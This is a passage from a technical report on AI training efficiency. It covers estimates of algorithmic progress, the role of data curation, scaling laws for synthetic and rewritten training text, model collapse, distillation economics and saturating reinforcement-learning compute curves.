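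That figure leaves out much of what AI companies now do. Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a developer can't keep improving its selection from the same archive indefinitely. The experiment included no text written by paid experts and did not test methods of producing synthetic text.

### Estimates from released models

The figures that forecasters usually cite are much higher, and come from looking back over models that developers had already released. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their parameter counts, training tokens, publication dates and scores at predicting standard texts. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both inputs grow with the calendar:

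effective parameters = N × e^(n × years)

effective data = D × e^(d × years)

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, "years" is the time since a reference year, and n and d are the fitted growth rates. If d is positive, a token used in 2023 was as useful as several tokens used in 2012. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

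Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of nearly 3x a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the estimate with updated data and gave an interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

Publication year is the only variable in these equations that represents better methods. If models from 2023 beat models from 2019 with the same parameters and tokens, the fit counts the difference as growth, whether the cause was cleaner text, a better optimiser or something else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output left after accounting for labour and capital. Here the leftover is called "algorithmic progress", though it also includes any gains from better data.

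d measures how efficiently a model uses its tokens, and a better optimiser can improve that as much as better text can, so splitting the leftover into n and d does not separate design from data. The split is also unstable. Anson Ho, the study's first author, writes in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the fit attributed most of the gain to data efficiency, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

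Byrnes doubts that better data contributed much to this estimate. The scores measured how well models predicted a fixed set of texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and he argues that carefully selecting training data improves those predictions far less than it improves answers to benchmark questions. If he is right, most of the 3x a year came from something other than better data.

Benchmark-based estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of capability using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, two models can be compared even if they never took the same one. Epoch AI estimates the resulting gain in compute efficiency at 6x a year by the main method, with intervals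 for different model families ranging from 2x to 50x. An alternative method gives 20x a year. These figures also include some of the benefit of post-training.

Ho's overall best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a gain of about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next. One weakness is that trends often rest on a handful of models, because developers rarely disclose training compute. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244 million-fold gain if that rate continued for a year.

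Another weakness is the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Ho reports a critique by Parker Whitfill that, for this reason alone, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues propose a different explanation for the 3x a year, in which neither data nor a steady stream of inventions is the main cause. They began by removing innovations one at a time from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters to see how much more compute it would need. Removing any one of them raised the compute needed by less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the dominant design before the Transformer), were worth 7.9x. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, including 3x for better datasets, brought the total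 to about 76x. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 22,000x for the same period.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. In both designs, the part of the loss above the unavoidable floor fell smoothly as compute grew, but at different rates:

Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute the LSTM needs. It grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the two therefore grows as compute to the power 0.39, which means that every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs it is roughly 6x. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a leading model of 2023 by their reckoning, the curves put the advantage in the thousands. Gundlach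 and colleagues break down the total at that budget as follows:

| Change | Gain | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other tested changes | 2.6x | No |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360x | |

Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on how to split compute between model size and training data. The gain from switching to the better split depends on scale, because the old advice, though always wrong, wasted a lot of compute only in large training runs. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18x at 10²⁴.

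On this account, much of the measured progress comes from developers training ever larger models with a design from 2017. If the only improvement after the Transformer had been correcting that split, efficiency measured against the LSTM would still have risen every year, because budgets were rising. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with growing budgets improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant 2x advantage over ordinary Transformers.

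A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the older estimate should separate the two effects, because it includes models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. That is true in principle, but the later models in the data are also mostly the larger ones, which makes the separation unreliable.

The weak point of the rival account is how far it extrapolates. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the team projects the curves across roughly five further orders of magnitude in compute. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent can put the total gain as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large scale than Transformers, and better settings might narrow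 the gap. Epoch AI's essay quotes a gain of over 20,000x at 10²³ FLOPs from the first version of the paper, while the numbers here come from a later revision. The size of the total gain is much less certain than its direction, which is credible because the Transformer pulled steadily ahead within the range the team tested.

Patel and Han's experiment does not contradict it, because both large items in the table lie outside their comparison. GPT-2, their starting point, was already a Transformer. They also chose the best model size at every budget, which gave the 2019 recipe a correction that nobody made until 2022. They measured the smaller changes to recipes since GPT-2, and their 24 percent a year is close to Byrnes's estimate of about 30 percent for improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018. Neither experiment shows how much those later changes are worth at 10²⁴ FLOPs or more.

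Gundlach and colleagues did not run any experiments on data either. They suggest that data selection may account for part of the remaining 6.5x gap between their total and the 22,000x figure.

### The case for data, and the reply

If training efficiency improved 10x a year, it should have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024. Yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Ho makes this comparison in the Epoch AI essay and finds it hard to believe that differences in architecture explain a factor of a million. Ho credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument for an alternative explanation.

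Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now process their text heavily, write much of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they want the model to do. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and its customers would hardly spend that much if the data did not help. Millidge also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which did unusually well for their size after training on carefully chosen and synthetic text.

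The spending shows that buyers expect better results from the data, but it can't be converted into a compute gain. It also covers post-training material, including RL tasks. Ho's own doubt comes from some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still find very fast progress. But he also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than gains that appear only as compute grows can.

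Patel and Han's results favour data, but they warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making large training runs possible. As runs grow, the adjustments to the parameters can become extremely large or shrink to almost zero, memory runs out, and chips sit idle waiting for one another. Much work on model design has gone into solving these problems. FlashAttention computes one of the Transformer's central operations while moving far less data in and out of memory. It can make training much faster, but this gain doesn't show up in a comparison by FLOPs because the number of FLOPs stays the same.

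Small experiments cannot measure how much better model design helps developers scale, because the old recipes mostly still work at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If the 2019 recipe breaks down at 10²⁴ FLOPs, it never reaches the target score, so its successor's compute gain has no finite value. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Better data made each FLOP more productive, and better model design let developers use many more FLOPs, which is usually counted as growth in compute.

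### Why Meta's tenfold gain cannot be divided

Companies usually announce efficiency gains for a complete new system, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data. In his talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026), Ari Morcos, whose company DatologyAI sells data curation, reports that changing only the dataset, from the original to a curated version, raised the accuracy of a model for images and text by about 14 percentage points. He also reports that the curated model used 145 times less training compute than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and came within about a point of it. Only the first result isolates the effect of the data, because the second also reflects every other difference between the two developers' models.

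Meta made a claim of the second kind in April 2026, when it released a model called Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that Meta's new pretraining recipe matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law and compared the FLOPs needed to reach a given level of performance, much as Patel and Han did. It did not say which performance measure it used.

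Over the preceding nine months, Meta had changed the architecture, optimisation and data selection together. The tenfold gain could be 5x from data and 2x from architecture and optimisation, or the reverse. Separating the two would take at least two more sets of runs, one with the new data and the old recipe and one with the old data and the new recipe. Meta has published neither. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta has not disclosed the model's architecture, parameter count or training data either.

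## Deciding how much synthetic text to add

Filtering can only select from text that already exists. A developer that wants more of some kind of text, such as worked solutions or clear explanations, can have a model write it. This takes compute both to write the text and to train another model on it. The developer therefore needs to know what share of its training text should be synthetic and how much that share would help.

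### Where the new information comes from

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example of training on text that a model wrote from scratch. For phi-1, in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote programming textbooks and exercises without source documents, so their content came from what GPT-3.5 had learned from its own, much larger training set. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft argues in its report on the later Phi-4 that such text mainly helps reasoning in large training runs, where more web pages add little. Microsoft also acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

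Rewriting starts from a natural document. For example, a model might turn a web page about interest rates into a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the page, but the model changes the format and can add facts it learned in training.

In distillation, the student can train on text the teacher generated or on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The probabilities contain more information because they include how likely the teacher considers each alternative, whereas natural text contains only the word its writer chose. This information comes from the teacher's training data and the compute used to learn from it.

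The three methods overlap. Training on a textbook written by GPT-3.5 is a form of distillation, and so is training on a rewritten page if the rewriter can add information that the page lacks. To judge a result, readers need to know whether the model that wrote the synthetic text was trained on text that the new model was not. If it had no such extra text, any gain must come from presenting the same facts in forms that are easier to learn.

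Kang and colleagues compared two of the methods in a study of more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite web pages and to write textbooks from keywords. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web pages, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. In the larger runs, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. A mixture with one third textbooks also beat web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not.

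Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text that excluded code and mathematics, but the Phi textbooks were meant to teach reasoning and programming, so this is not a fair test of the Phi approach. It does suggest that textbooks are a poor substitute for ordinary text when the aim is to predict ordinary text.

### The rewriting law

Roberts and colleagues extended the Hoffmann formula to cover rewrites:

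L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of unique natural tokens available. The first two terms are unchanged, but E, the unavoidable part of the loss, now depends on R:

E(R) = E₀ − λn × ln(1 − (1 − ρn)R) − λs × ln(ρs + (1 − ρs)R)

To derive this, they divided the test text into passages that natural text covers better and passages that rewrites cover better. λn and λs are the weights of the two groups. ρn is how well rewrites cover the first group compared with natural text, and ρs is how well natural text covers the second compared with rewrites. Raising R reduces the share of natural text, which increases the loss on the first group but reduces the loss on the second.

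The last term is a repetition penalty adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

Here (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text. F is zero until that number exceeds one. The constant s sets how much rewrites reduce the harm from repetition.

When natural text is plentiful, F disappears, and E(R) alone determines which share gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training. The table shows E(R), calculated from the fitted constants in bits per byte, alongside the loss of four models that Roberts and colleagues trained with about 10²² FLOPs each.

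| Share of rewrites | Penalty for thinner natural text | Penalty for too few rewrites | E(R) | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.806 | 1.061 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.730 | No run |
| 32% | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.723 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.725 | 0.988 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0 | 0.790 | 1.052 |

Raising the share of rewrites in the training data from zero to 10 percent brings over nine tenths of the benefit. The loss barely changes between 32 and 50 percent, so missing the exact optimum matters little. Training only on rewrites loses most of the gain.

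### What the rewrites cost

A rewriter with N_r parameters spends about 2N_r FLOPs on each token it reads and 2N_r on each token it writes. If a rewrite is as long as its source, the total is:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

Dividing the second term by the first gives the overhead, 0.67 × R × N_r/N. A rewriter as large as the target model therefore adds 0.67R times the training compute, and a much smaller one adds very little.

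| Target model | Rewriter | Share of rewrites | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 32% | 126% |
| 3 billion | 3 billion | 32% | 21% |
| 3 billion | 3 billion | 71% | 47% |
| 21.9 billion | 1.7 billion | 32% | 1.7% |

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. It also assumes that the rewriter generates text in batches large enough to keep the chips busy. And it counts all the compute used to generate the rewrites toward each training run, though a developer can reuse them in later runs.

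Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text can shrink a reported gain considerably. Kang and colleagues found a 5-to-10-fold speed-up without counting it. When training a 1-billion-parameter model, having a 7-billion-parameter model write a third of the text multiplies the run's total compute by about 2.6, which would reduce the gain to 2x to 4x.

The rewriter does not need to be very large. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion model's rewrites were better training data than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from models of different sizes. When rewrites made up 13 percent of the training text, those from a 550-million-parameter model worked slightly better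 than those from a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's rewrites worked less well than the larger model's when the training text was all rewrites.

### When natural text is plentiful

In their first experiment, Roberts and colleagues had more natural text than they could use. It came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model trained on 11 trillion tokens, rewrote pages as maths lessons, tutorials, tables and lists of questions.

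They fitted the law to several hundred small runs and used it to find the best share of rewritten text at larger budgets. On Paloma, a set of 16 kinds of text, the best share rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 percent at 10²². It rose because rewriting took up less of the compute budget, not because larger models learn more from rewrites. In the law, the share that minimises E(R) is about 33 percent at every scale. But at the smallest budget the rewriter is six times the size of the target model, so rewriting uses much of the compute, while at the largest it uses almost none.

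Roberts and colleagues used runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the loss of a run with 33 times as much compute, and their prediction was accurate to within 1.1 percent. The larger run trained a model with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens, or about 3.5 tokens per parameter. Developers train the models they release on far more tokens per parameter.

The measured gain looks very large when converted to compute. The fitted curve for natural text alone, 0.806 + 67.3 × C^(−0.1096), gives 1.066 at 10²² FLOPs, and the best mixture lowers that by 0.0825. A developer using only natural text would need about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to get the same reduction, so the compute-efficiency gain would be around 32x. No run tested the curve at that much compute, and a second fit by the same team implies an even larger gain.

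Most of the improvement, though, comes from a gap in the natural text. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. A third of the average improvement on Paloma came from a single source, a collection of programming languages. On the eight sources of general web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and scientific papers, the average improvement was only 0.0065 bits per byte. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 61.9 to 62.2 percent. A developer could have filled much of the gap by adding human-written code.

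A smaller experiment supports this reading. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger web corpus, the best share of synthetic text fell to about 8 percent and the reduction in loss fell to 0.006. If that reduction held at 10²² FLOPs, the same calculation would give a gain of about 1.2x. This figure is rough because the DCLM models had fewer than 700 million parameters, but the gap between 32x and 1.2x is far too large for that to explain. The DCLM result also casts doubt on the speed-up in the study by Kang and colleagues, who started from unfiltered web pages. Their rewriter did some tidying that a good filter could have done with much less compute.

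### Whether a model can surpass its rewriter

Roberts and colleagues report that their 21.9-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than its rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This matters to developers at the frontier because rewriting would be useless to them if a model could never surpass its rewriter.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model of the same size trained only on natural text also beat the rewriter on six sources, so rewrites account for four of the wins. The instruction-tuned version is also easy to beat, because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The new model beats the SmolLM2 base model on only three sources.

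Still, there's no reason to expect the rewriter to set a hard limit on the new model. The new model is larger and also trains on natural text, so it can learn things the rewriter didn't. The harder case for rewriting is when no stronger model exists and natural text is scarce.

### When natural text is scarce

Roberts and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where every model had the same 5 billion natural tokens. For each target size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size for one pass over those tokens. They then taught it to follow instructions by tuning it on 7 million tokens of rewrites from a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. Apart from that small set, the rewriter saw only data that the target would also see.

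They measured compute in passes, where one pass is the compute needed to train the target once on all 5 billion tokens of natural text. With a budget of 24 passes and a rewrite share of 71 percent, the target trains on about 81 billion tokens. About 58 billion of these are rewrites, each used once. The rest come from fewer than five passes over the natural text, which is close to the number at which repetition still does little harm. With natural text alone, the target would repeat the same 5 billion tokens for all 24 passes.

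At a budget of 3 units, the best share for the 3-billion-parameter model was 13 percent. At 24 units it was 71 percent, and the model's loss was 1.165 bits per byte, compared with 1.512 for natural text alone. Much of that difference came from overfitting, which a developer would avoid by stopping training earlier, but even the best saved version of the natural-text model scored 1.241, well behind the mixture. Rewrites beat the best run on natural text at every model size tested. Counting the rewriter's own pretraining would add one unit to the budget, an increase of 4 percent at 24 units but a third at 3.

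The improvement probably came from training on the same material in many different forms, which makes memorising the exact wording less useful. Little of it can have come from new knowledge, since the rewriter had almost none to add. But better training settings for repeated text could give some of the same benefit. Roberts and colleagues took their settings from a small reference run and did not tune them separately for heavy repetition, and strong weight decay is known to greatly reduce overfitting. On general-knowledge questions, natural text alone also remained better up to a budget of 6.

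In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) did tune the baseline for repetition. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, adjusting weight decay and the number of passes each time. They then added up to 32 rewrites of each page, written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same drop that 1.48 times as much natural text would have produced, and it had nearly stopped falling by the 32nd rewrite.

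Kim and colleagues got further by keeping related text together. Developers usually shuffle rewrites among all the other documents. The researchers instead joined all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, which raised the gain in data efficiency to 1.64x. In another version, they cut the page into pieces and had the Llama model write a rationale at each cut, explaining how the next piece follows from the earlier ones. This raised the gain to 1.80x. With 4 pieces of synthetic text per page, the better of these two methods lowered the loss by 0.02 more than plain rewriting did. With 32 pieces, it lowered the loss by 0.07 more.

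These gains are in data efficiency, and the method would be a poor choice for anyone short of compute. If the Llama model processed the page again for each rewrite, generating the 32 rewrites took about 25 times as much compute as one training pass over them. The Llama model was also trained on far more text than the target model, so some of the gain may be distillation. Kim and colleagues think the gain would persist with a rewriter trained on the same data as the target, and the result with 5 billion tokens suggests that at least part of it would.

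### Whether the benefit fades in larger models

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on natural text with added repeats or paraphrases, and estimated how much fresh text the additions were worth. The value levels off as more are added. Their formula for the ceiling, as a multiple of the natural text, is:

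ceiling = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

D is the natural text here, and both fitted exponents are negative. Larger models gain less, and so do models with more text per parameter. At 20 natural tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give roughly:

| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrases can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 11 times the original text | 18 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
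| 7 billion | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

This forecast implies that even unlimited paraphrases would barely help a model with 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues reply that their model with 21.9 billion parameters did much better with rewrites than without them.

The two results may not conflict, because the papers tested on different text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on other text from the corpus they trained on. By the derivation of E(R), a perfect learner tested that way does best with no rewrites, because text from the same corpus resembles the test text most closely. Rewrites can then help only by making up for a shortage of natural text. Roberts and colleagues tested on Paloma, which includes kinds of text that their natural corpus lacked, so rewrites could help even without a shortage.

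Neither result shows what happens when a large model has too little natural text to train on. The pessimistic forecast extrapolates to models more than ten times larger than those tested, and its paraphrases all came from one small model. The reply to it is based on a training run that had plenty of natural text. A useful test would train a model of at least 7 billion parameters on too little natural text, then measure its loss on other text from the same source.

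### Writing new problems

A rewriter can produce only a limited number of useful versions of a page. SynthLLM, a method from Microsoft and several universities, is designed to get around this limit by combining ideas from different pages. It extracts mathematical concepts from web documents, links them across documents and has a model write questions that draw on several of these concepts. A model then writes the answers.

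Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, used these questions to continue training Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured error on MATH, a set of competition problems, and fitted a curve in the number of synthetic tokens, D:

error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

The constant D_l stands for what the model had already learned before this training. The fit predicts that gains start to level off near 300 billion tokens:

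| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion model, accuracy on MATH | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Only the first row comes from training runs; the rest is extrapolated. The plateau is at 67 times as many tokens as the largest run used, and by 1 trillion tokens the curves put the smaller model ahead of the larger one, which is hard to believe. The experiment shows steady gains up to 4.5 billion tokens for models that already had some mathematical ability, but it gives no reliable estimate of where those gains end. A plateau on one mathematics test would also be weak evidence about a general training corpus.

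### When distillation saves compute

Whether distillation saves compute depends on who trains the teacher. The teacher here, SmolLM2, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, 11 times as much as the largest model trained on its rewrites. Roberts and colleagues could ignore that compute because SmolLM2 was free to download.

On FineWeb-Edu, using the rewriter would save compute in a single run, even if a developer had to train it first. Training both models took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, while matching the result with natural text alone would have taken 3.2 × 10²³, if the extrapolated curve is right. On DCLM, where the gain is 1.2x, each run at 10²² FLOPs saves only about 2 × 10²¹, so it would take around fifty such runs to save as much compute as training the rewriter used.

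*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about students that learn from a teacher's probabilities. Distillation beats ordinary training for smaller budgets if the teacher already exists or will train many students. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly generally works better.

This suits a company that trains one very large model and then sells several smaller ones. The company needs the large model anyway, and it spends little to give each smaller one its knowledge.

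### Model collapse

The main worry about synthetic text is that errors build up when models train on one another's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted the original articles less well, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round, the decline was small.

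Part of the mechanism is sampling. Suppose a fact appears once in a million documents, and a perfect model writes a million new ones that keep every fact at the same frequency on average. The fact has a 37 percent chance of appearing in none of them. If it is missing, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can any later one. After ten rounds, the chance of losing it rises to 84 percent. Common facts survive, so each generation looks normal on common topics even as rare facts disappear. Real models also make mistakes, which the next generation learns as if they were true.

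Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the original data can be kept. They compared replacing the training set in each round with adding the new synthetic text to everything collected before. Models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. They also proved, for a simple regression model, that if each round replaces the data, error from noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one. If each round adds to the data, the first round's error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are.

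That guarantee assumes that the training set keeps growing. After ten rounds that each add as much synthetic text as there was natural text at the start, natural text makes up one eleventh of the set. A developer who can train on only a fixed number of tokens would have to drop some text, and the natural text would stay only if the developer chose to keep it.

Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) in which synthetic text damaged a model with 124 million parameters even when it made up only 1 percent of the training data. Kang's team found no such effect with rewrites, and every mixture of rewrites and web pages they tested had a lower projected floor than web pages alone. The synthetic textbooks they tested did show signs of the predicted damage, especially in small runs. A plausible reason is that a model rewriting a web page has to follow its source, and the sources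 are as varied as the web, while a model writing a textbook from only a keyword defaults to its most probable text.

Narrowing can be hard to see in an average score. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly smaller range of words than web pages, and that words missing from the training text caused some of the largest errors in testing. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the model trained only on rewrites was much better at mathematics and code than the one trained on natural text, and its average loss on Paloma was slightly lower. But its loss was 11 percent higher on one collection of Wikipedia articles and 12 percent higher on a set of old newspaper articles.

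Rewriters also add errors. One page in FineWeb-Edu says that African leaders adopted NEPAD, a development programme, in 2001. SmolLM2's rewrite adds that five states created it in 1999, a date that appears nowhere on the page. Roberts and colleagues found arithmetic mistakes and a contradiction of the source in other examples, but did not measure how common such errors were. A wrong date barely changes the average loss on a test, but someone who asks the model about NEPAD might notice it.

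None of these runs shows what happens at the frontier. The largest had 21.9 billion parameters and 76 billion training tokens, while leading developers train on tens of trillions. The experiments on large mixtures also stop after one round of synthetic text, and the ones that continue for many rounds use very small models. Frontier developers are already several rounds in, because their models train on text from earlier models, including successful attempts at RL tasks, and on web pages that other companies' models helped to write. Roberts and colleagues tried to keep such pages out of their natural text by discarding everything collected from 2023 onward, but a company can't do that if its model has to know about recent events.

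## Estimating how far reinforcement learning compute will carry a model

A developer with spare compute can always produce more rollouts. To estimate how long extra rollouts keep improving a model, several teams have fitted curves to RL runs, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did for pretraining. Most of these curves flatten as compute increases.

### One training step

Most public work uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or a close variant. The model attempts each task in a batch several times, and the grader scores every attempt. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the same task, then adjusts the parameters to make tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and tokens in worse-than-average attempts less likely. Training runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan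 and colleagues, 2025) usually used 48 mathematics problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or 768 rollouts.

Suppose a model gets one of these problems right in 4 of its 16 attempts, and the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an "advantage" of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage because the grader scores only the final answer. If a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour too, and this effect averages out only over many attempts.

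If all 16 attempts are right, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. If all 16 are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is again zero. In both cases the model learns nothing from the task, and the compute for those rollouts is wasted. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of solving the task | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 512 attempts |
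|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 40% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% | 99% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 72% | 99% |

As the model trains on a fixed set of tasks, it solves more of them nearly every time, and it almost never solves many of the others. Useful comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task therefore become rarer.

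### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues describe the result with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, after C units of RL compute. It is measured on tasks from the same collection as the training tasks but kept out of training. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

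For example, a model might start at 0.25, with a ceiling of 0.61, a B of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). These values are invented.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.430 | |
| 16,000 | 0.538 | 0.108 |
| 64,000 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 256,000 | 0.604 | 0.016 |

The last step uses 192,000 GPU-hours and adds less than two points, while the 12,000 hours after the midpoint added almost eleven. Well past the midpoint, each fourfold increase in compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by nearly 4^B, which is 4 in this example but would be 16 if B were 2. In the real mathematics runs, B was between about 1.7 and 2.4, so those curves were steeper and flattened sooner than this one, leaving little to gain from more compute after that point.

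### How well the curve predicts

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. One pass over the problems took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours went through them about ten times.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and do not follow the formula well. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores from the second half were close to the predicted curve.

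This test was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted values, the model had already made 93 percent of its total gain after 50,000 hours. The second half of the run could add only about 5 percent more, at most 0.03 in pass rate, and repeat runs suggest a margin of error of 0.02 on the ceiling. The run therefore can't confirm the exact shape of the curve. It does show that the gains shrank, because the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 hours added more than two and a half times as much as the next doubling.

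The flattening was also hard to foresee with a power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining. When the team fitted one to the same first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The saturating formula gave 0.645 with both cutoffs.

A second long run used Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours again predicted the results well up to 45,000, nearly three times as far.

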